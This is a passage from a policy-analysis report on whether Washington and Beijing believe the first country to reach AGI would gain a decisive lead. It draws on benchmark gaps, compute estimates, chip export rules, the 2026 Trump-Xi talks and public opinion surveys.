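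The results of the two tests are compatible. Choosing the next experiment on a defined task is easier than coming up with a new method, and a loop that runs without people would need AI to do both. Epoch AI's result is evidence against such a loop already running when those models were new. It doesn't show how long AI will continue to fall short of what the loop requires, and when an ability doubles every three months, a result showing that models failed a test is soon out of date.

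### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best estimates put China several months behind the United States. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

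In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that America's lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best American models, in tests of front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

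Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12. British and American government testers found it well behind the newest models at cyber tasks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind overall. He thought the gap had shrunk when measured in months, but that "the months are denser now", meaning more progress happens in each.

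Gaps expressed as percentages look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives about 3 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June.

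A small gap in test scores can hide a large difference between models. If one model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and another 92 per cent, their scores differ by about 3 per cent, but the second model makes 60 per cent more mistakes. As models approach full marks, the gap in scores has to shrink even if one model is far better at harder work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap between the countries' best models has almost closed, but also that people increasingly question how reliable the benchmarks are.

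Estimates in months suggest that the gap fluctuates without clearly closing or widening. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and later four to seven months behind. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. If American AI had already begun to improve itself explosively, one would expect the gap in capability to widen steadily. However, these tests mostly cover models that companies have released, and a company could use a better one privately for its own research.

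### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two data centres can't establish the gap between the two countries, but national figures also show a large American lead. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl says American companies have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have about 10 per cent.

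If China's computing power doubled every year, it would take almost three years to grow sevenfold. Yet China's models are only months behind, partly because a follower knows which methods work and doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

The shortage of chips would probably matter more in an intelligence explosion. Once AI does the research, computing power determines how many artificial researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can try. A country with seven times the chips could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. It might not progress seven times as fast, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. But a Chinese laboratory that had matched the best American model could still fall behind.

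The balance could also change. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) point out that China generated more electricity in 2024 than the United States, the European Union and India combined. They think it could build the world's largest data centres faster and more cheaply than the United States if it had the chips. A lead in computing power today is good evidence about who would be ahead in an explosion next year, but much weaker evidence about who would be ahead in one in 2035.

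### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to download somebody else's model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run and modify it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best models with published weights were an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, slightly more than the three months in an earlier estimate. Any country with enough chips can therefore have AI a few months behind the frontier without training its own.

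Followers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Forethought notes that a company selling access to its AI lets foreign developers collect those answers. Mowshowitz thinks that Kimi K3 is partly a product of distillation and that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Distillation depends on the leader continuing to sell access, and a leader might keep its best models to itself during an explosion, when followers would need distillation most.

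Ideas are harder to contain. Forethought points out that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single graph of how performance rose with computing power made similar systems much easier to build. Researchers who change jobs also take years of knowledge about failed experiments to their new employers. China has many companies that could use such knowledge. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

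A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay, objects that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal, its rivals' spies don't become 100 times faster too. The objection is strong when the follower has to learn techniques and rebuild the system itself, because a method that takes a spy three months to explain is long out of date by the time the follower learns it.

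Theft of the model itself is different, because a copied file contains everything the leader's AI could do on the day of the theft. In the six-month example, the follower faces a ratio of 64. If it steals a copy that is one month old, the ratio falls to 2, and with equal chips it would stay there. With a seventh of the chips, the follower would begin to fall behind again and would need another theft. How long a lead lasts may therefore depend more on the security of a few computer systems than on anything about intelligence, so even a leader that believed in a decisive advantage would have to doubt whether it could keep it to itself.

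### Does using AI matter more than inventing it?

A country might fall behind in inventing AI and still gain more from it than the leader does. Klaassen and McDonald argue that power comes from using AI across an economy, and that models close to the frontier are good enough for most factories, hospitals and banks. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* finds that spreading a technology usually brings greater returns than small improvements in performance.

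They think China may be years ahead in this respect. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. It also has about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States. In one survey, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. Many of these examples show automation in general, though, and a country can have many robots without being good at using advanced AI.

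Kahl is more cautious. He thinks the countries are competing in several areas at once, including model quality, computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in machines and weapons. Winning in one area doesn't guarantee winning in the others. He expects an uneven balance, with American companies selling the most advanced services and Chinese companies spreading cheaper technology and building AI into factories.

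*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in August 2026, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. It raises the question of how having AGI would give one country power over another, which matters for claims about a decisive lead. The answer may differ for exports, weapons and alliances, and a country could gain power through one while losing it through another.

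If these writers are right, the prize gap in the RAND race model is smaller than talk of a single winner suggests, because the second country to reach AGI could still do very well. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, similarly thinks neither country is likely to pull far ahead. That would require a breakthrough the other couldn't copy, and Chinese laboratories have been following American ones within months at a fraction of the cost.

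Believers in a decisive lead can reply that all this evidence comes from ordinary technologies, which took decades to spread. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems doing research could compress decades of technological development into years or months. China's advantage in using AI would then have little time to take effect, because the leader might be many generations ahead by the time Chinese factories had adopted one generation of AI.

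The reply works better for software than for things made in factories. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Better AI might shorten those times considerably, but a leader with a six-month window can't count on finishing even one factory before the follower has similar AI. If the follower then steals the designs and has more factories, it might be the first to build the weapons in large numbers. So a fast takeoff would reduce the value of being good at using AI, but might not eliminate it.

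### Would anyone see a permanent lead coming?

Ord shows why governments may not get a clear warning that an explosion has begun. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule it out. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, an analyst might conclude that it was heading for infinity. The same numbers fit a path that keeps accelerating but never reaches it. Near the borderline between the two, tiny differences lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI are far too rough to detect those differences.

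Popular measures can also mislead. The research group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord points out that this figure could rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, even while it remained poor at learning new skills or thinking creatively.

Generation times, meaning the time from one model to the next, would be more informative, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report them. If they fell from six months to six weeks, a six-month lead would equal four generations instead of one. Sytsma would also watch how fast countries put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware, and how much a model improves with use.

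But a rival would see the same reports. If it expected an explosion, it might treat the first short generation as the start of one, because in the six-month example the leader is almost ten times as capable three months after automating its research. If it doubted an explosion was coming, it could point to a gap that has stayed at several months since 2023.

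## Official statements and conduct: do Washington and Beijing hold the belief?

A government can treat a gap of several months as an emergency or as ordinary competition, depending on what it expects AI to do. President Biden's officials seem to have come close to believing that whichever country reached AGI first would permanently dominate the other. President Trump's administration talks even more about winning, but several of its officials have meant something less drastic than permanent dominance, and it has cleared sales of powerful chips to China. China's leaders show little sign of holding this belief, although there are some signs of growing interest in AGI.

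Outsiders can only infer from speeches, plans and conduct whether Washington and Beijing hold the belief. Conduct is usually the better evidence because governments have to give something up to act, but some actions are much more informative than others. Governments restrict exports of useful technology for many reasons, so a ban on chip sales to a rival doesn't reveal much about whether they believe in a decisive lead, whereas selling the chips is hard to reconcile with that belief.

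Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a government holds the belief. The analyst expects 90 per cent of believing governments to restrict chips, and 60 per cent of the others to do the same. If the government restricts chips, the chance that it holds the belief rises only to 39 per cent. If it sells them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

### How the belief reached the Biden White House

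Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a paper, written with the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that traces the story of a race mainly to American technology companies, investors and defence contractors.

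In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was unprepared. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips and equipment in October 2022.

ChatGPT came out a month later. According to Transformer, concern about AGI was already part of the reason for the controls, but senior officials became increasingly preoccupied with it only after ChatGPT. Three ideas then became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would have a decisive strategic advantage.

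The case for restricting chips is strong if AGI is close and the first country to get it wins for good. Export controls slow a rival down now, but they also give it a reason to build its own chips. If AGI is 20 years away, the rival has plenty of time to do that, and the controls may even backfire. If AGI is three years away and the winner's lead is permanent, the state of the rival's chip industry in ten years hardly matters.

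In January 2025, as Biden was leaving office, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with his senior team had returned to the subject of China, and that the team had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. This is fairly good evidence of how seriously these officials took the contest, because they spoke anonymously and had no more budgets to win, though they did have a record to defend. The reporting is weaker evidence of what they thought China would gain by getting ahead.

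The belief also appeared outside the White House. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. A government would have little reason to model its programme on the atomic bomb project if it expected AGI to be just another useful technology. But the commission can only make recommendations and doesn't have to fund them.

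Transformer attributes much of the administration's thinking to a small network. Several of the officials behind the export controls had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND and paid for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. When members of this network left government, the belief partly left with them.

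### What the Trump administration means by winning

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Although that line alone sounds like belief in a decisive lead, the plan's measures do not. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and the spread of American technology abroad.

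David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For officials who think this way, the race is a contest for customers. The loser would be poorer and less influential, but nobody would disarm it, and it could win the customers back later. In the RAND model, these officials' prize gap would be much smaller than that of Biden's advisers, even though both groups talked about a race with China.

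Trump himself went further in September 2026, proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to a New York Times report quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He said much the same to reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The slogan comes close to stating the belief, but he didn't explain what the winner would win, and he was playing down the need to slow AI development at the time. He could also have been referring only to economic leadership.

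Trump's choice of vocabulary makes American documents harder to interpret. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and told the United Nations in September that the US government would replace it with "super intelligence" in all its documents (ChinaTechNews, *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi*, 2026). American officials now use "SI" for any AI, including ordinary chatbots. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop certain foreign companies from using American chips to "train advanced SI models". Two years earlier that wording would have been striking evidence that the department was trying to keep superintelligence out of Chinese hands, but "SI" may now be only a substitute for "AI".

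Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific about the value of a lead, though not about how decisive it is. In May 2026 he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*), partly because he thought the American lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

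### Amodei's essay and its China clause

Also in September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he announced a precautionary slowdown. He argued that companies in democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead.

This turns Aschenbrenner's argument about a healthy lead into a limit on caution. If the American lead is seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured, then American companies can delay by at most seven months in total, however badly the safety work is going. Someone who thought that coming second would be unpleasant but tolerable could accept a much longer delay. Belief in a decisive lead therefore limits how long even people who are worried enough about AI to slow down would delay.

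In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard quotes Amodei's reason for the limit. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He writes that the Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they could use it, for instance in drones, to "militarily dominate democracies".

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. Like Kahl, he notes that different countries could lead in different areas. The important questions are whether one side can do something to the other that the other can't counter, do it at scale, and keep the advantage after the next model release. A fleet of drones also requires minerals, factories and trained soldiers, which a better model doesn't supply.

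That criticism is fair. Drones might win battles, but several democracies have nuclear weapons, and the quoted passage doesn't explain how China would dominate those countries. Bauschard's other main objection is weaker. He says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese state, but the quoted passage covers each possibility in turn.

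Bauschard also points out that an overwhelming American lead might make China think its time to act is running out. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Amodei's rule allows American companies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead, and it does nothing to reassure a rival frightened by that lead.

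### What the companies gain from the story

Amodei is one of many executives who have told Washington that it is in a race, and most of them wanted something from the government. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

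Defence contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement urging the president to win "the AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

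Other companies used China as an argument against regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned on a website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website. When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

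The companies disagree about what the race with China requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia makes the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back.

The executives may still be sincere, and a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays, and Transformer puts it at more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. One could call that a conflict of interest or a bet on what he believed. But the lobbying makes official statements weaker evidence of what officials believe. A politician who repeats that America must win the race may have concluded that AGI will be decisive,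 or may just be repeating a phrase heard in many meetings. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything will get it done.

### Chip sales

If a government thought the first country to reach AGI would win everything, it would be very reluctant to sell its rival the chips needed to get there. The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened restrictions on chip sales to China.

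Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China would have more reason to make its own. Three people familiar with the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The H200 is powerful enough to train advanced models, though it is not Nvidia's newest chip.

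On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chip exports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule aimed at Chinese companies that get round the restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. Sellers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. They also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The department used an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period.

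The rule's stated aim, to make it harder for companies in rival countries to train advanced models, fits a belief in a decisive lead, but its timing suggests another cause. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal involving a businesswoman at Megaspeed, a data-centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China's foreign ministry called a smear. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of the scandal's influence on policy.

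The administration was also divided. Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The article also reports that investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. Officials who thought these chips might decide which country dominates the world would probably have acted sooner, without waiting for a scandal.

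The sales are compatible with a strong belief in the importance of AI. As in Powell's model, a government that expects power to shift gradually can let its rival buy some chips in return for something useful, such as a trade truce. A government that expects a sudden intelligence explosion has much less reason to do so. The sales are therefore fairly strong evidence that the officials who approved them did not expect such an explosion soon, or at least did not act on that expectation.

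### Money, secrecy and control of the laboratories

American public spending on AI doesn't look like a Manhattan Project either. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in American AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Even with the Pentagon's $1.8 billion added, the government's share is small.

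Low government spending is weaker evidence against the belief than it first appears. Roosevelt's government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have built one. If private investors are already spending enough on AI to win, a government that believes in a decisive lead can save its money and remove obstacles for them, which is roughly what the Action Plan set out to do.

It is harder to explain why such a government would leave the results in private hands. The leading companies sell access to very capable models around the world. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the guests at the state dinner included Altman, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. A guest list is weak evidence, but a government that regarded these companies' research as the most important military secret in history would presumably want to keep the people who knew it further from the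 rival's head of state.

The Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic, a leading American AI laboratory, a supply chain risk in a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even while American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Pentagon was apparently trying to punish the company and intimidate others. A government bent on reaching superintelligence first would hesitate to weaken one of its best contenders, but a government that expected AI to be decisive would also care a great deal about who controls it. The dispute is therefore consistent with Washington either holding or not holding the belief.

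### What Chinese plans and conduct suggest

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer describes it as a plan for using AI across industries, mostly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three transformed the world, but countries that adopted them later did not lose their independence within a few months as a result.

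Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, says the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graham Webster of Stanford finds that the American story of one laboratory crossing a threshold and beginning a new era has few parallels in Chinese discussion. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses.

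Prominent Chinese scientists are also more likely to doubt the American route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for AGI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that real general intelligence will have to act in the physical world. If they are right, nobody will reach AGI just by training larger language models on more chips, and an American lead in chips matters less.

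One reason to be careful with this evidence is that China may be making the best of its position. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, notes that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialized data and fewer advanced chips. A government that believed in a decisive lead but couldn't get the chips to pursue one might publish the same plans.

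Official statements may also conceal what a government believes. Stalin belittled the atomic bomb in public while his scientists were hurrying to build one. A Chinese government that was secretly racing would have good reason to talk about factories and old people instead. Segal also describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technologies such as AI quickly from companies to the armed forces.

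The Chinese government's use of the chips it has is therefore more revealing than its plans. A country that was short of chips and expected AGI to decide everything would concentrate them in one or two projects. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralize computing power, which any serious state effort would need. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. The AI developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A secret project could escape notice for a while, but taking chips from companies that depend on them would be hard to hide. The lack of centralization is probably the best available evidence that China's leaders don't hold the belief, or didn't in the first half of 2026.

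Chinese interest in AGI seems to be growing from a low level. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which the AI+ Initiative did not. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. But the plan's wording is cautious and doesn't commit the government to any method or date, and the company heads may be speaking partly to impress investors. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

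American advocates of racing mostly answer that this will change. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to take AGI seriously eventually, and a race could then begin very quickly. The absence of a Chinese crash programme today can't refute his prediction. But it means the case for racing rests on what China might come to believe, and American conduct could help persuade it.

### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

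Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol on best practices to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

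Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the main results. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November, and agreed to create a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

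The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the same agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Beijing may have accepted the American term only out of politeness to a host with strong views on terminology. Given this difference in wording, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that Beijing has started to worry about superintelligence.

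Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the incident channel. By mid-November the governments still hadn't explained publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

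Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Straits Times, 2026), which carried his remarks, also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

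Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider gathering of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

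Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant. Xinhua mentions neither the guardrails nor a session of the new dialogue, so neither supports a strong conclusion. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

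The talks do not show that Washington and Beijing reject the idea of a decisive first-mover advantage, because nothing they are known to have agreed limits how fast either may develop AI. A warning channel and shared testing methods help with accidents and terrorists, which threaten both countries whoever is ahead. Two governments that firmly believed in a decisive lead could agree to these measures and keep racing. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

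Each side also has bargaining reasons for what it says. Xi's talk of human control requires China to give up little and makes the United States look reckless. Bessent's claim that the American lead brought Beijing into talks is useful to a government that wants to keep that lead. The claim could also be true, since a country that is behind has more to gain from limits that apply to both.

### Has one side's declared belief changed the other's behaviour?

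In the clearest examples, the United States reacted to China. The 2017 plan alarmed American officials because it announced an ambition to lead, and the controls and bigger Pentagon budgets followed. On the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said this proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order on AI, which Sacks thought had restricted American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. In both cases Americans were responding to evidence of Chinese ambition or ability, though nobody in Beijing had said that AGI would bring decisive power.

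Influence in the other direction is harder to show. Officials who feared a decisive lead helped design the American chip controls, which gave China a strong reason to make its own chips, so the belief probably did affect Chinese industry indirectly. But China wanted to lead in AI before the controls, and would have wanted its own chips anyway. The promise to explore AGI appeared in the Five-Year Plan after several years of loud American talk about a race, but also after several years of startling progress in AI, which would interest any government.

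There is better evidence of an effect on the debate inside China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it illustrates how the security dilemma would work in practice, because officials in Beijing who want to go slowly would have to explain why the Americans' announcement doesn't matter.

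Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. So far it has come true only in part, because American leaders have declared a race many times since 2017 but China has not started a crash programme in response.

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both slowed their companies' work, and Altman said that no amount of competitive pressure could justify recklessness. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump and Xi both rebuffed American technologists' calls to slow down, even as their officials were settling the details of the warning channel.

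## Surveys, experiments and wargames

Outsiders have to infer what governments believe from evidence such as speeches and export rules. Researchers can question ordinary people directly and use laboratory experiments to test how they respond to different situations. The results give some support to the idea that people act less aggressively when less depends on coming first. In simple games, players seem to strike less often when a first strike does less damage, and they start fewer preventive wars when the coming shift in power is smaller. But none of the studies described here varied how decisive people thought a lead in AI would be and then measured their behavior, so the evidence about the belief itself is indirect.

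### What Americans want from an AI race

In the spring of 2025, RAND asked a representative panel of 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent rated its importance 10 out of 10, and 72 per cent rated it at least 6. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader.

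People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want to seize the opportunities of a promising technology, and that worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of rivalry. Another possible explanation is that people who like new technology both try chatbots and want their country to be good at making them. But if learning about AI had convinced people that the lead would be decisive, one would expect them to worry more about China having it.

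Americans seem less concerned in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), though the two surveys used different scales. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. The share who called it extremely or very important was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 per cent among those under 30.

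Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI, and 36 per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States, and a third weren't sure. By most measures, the United States is ahead. If Americans who think China is ahead also thought that second place meant losing their country's independence, they would probably be close to panic. The overall figures don't suggest panic, although they don't show how people who think China is ahead answered the question about leadership.

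People can want their country to be first in AI because of jobs or pride without believing that the lead would be decisive. RAND and Pew did not measure that belief, because neither asked whether the country that came second could ever catch up, or whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

People can also believe in a decisive first-mover advantage without wanting to race. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates caution, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 23 per cent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. Half preferred that the United States use its lead to stop any country from building such a system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Respondents who gave the second answer could still believe that building it first would bring a decisive advantage.

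The institute's wording probably raised support for the cautious position it favours. In another question, the cautious option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists, and 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose it. But a different pollster got a similar result two years later. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

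In a survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 54 per cent of Americans called winning the AI race very or somewhat important. Democrats and members of Generation Z were more likely to say that AI is not a race than to call winning it a top priority. The "not a race" answer is the closest in these polls to doubt about a decisive lead, but some respondents may have meant only that countries should cooperate.

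Voters might therefore give a president more room to slow down than the talk in Washington suggests, but the president might not realize it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public and found that elites systematically misjudged what the public thought.

### Three messages about an arms race

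In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) ran a survey experiment with the polling company YouGov to test whether arguments about an AI race could change people's minds. All 2,000 American respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read one further message.

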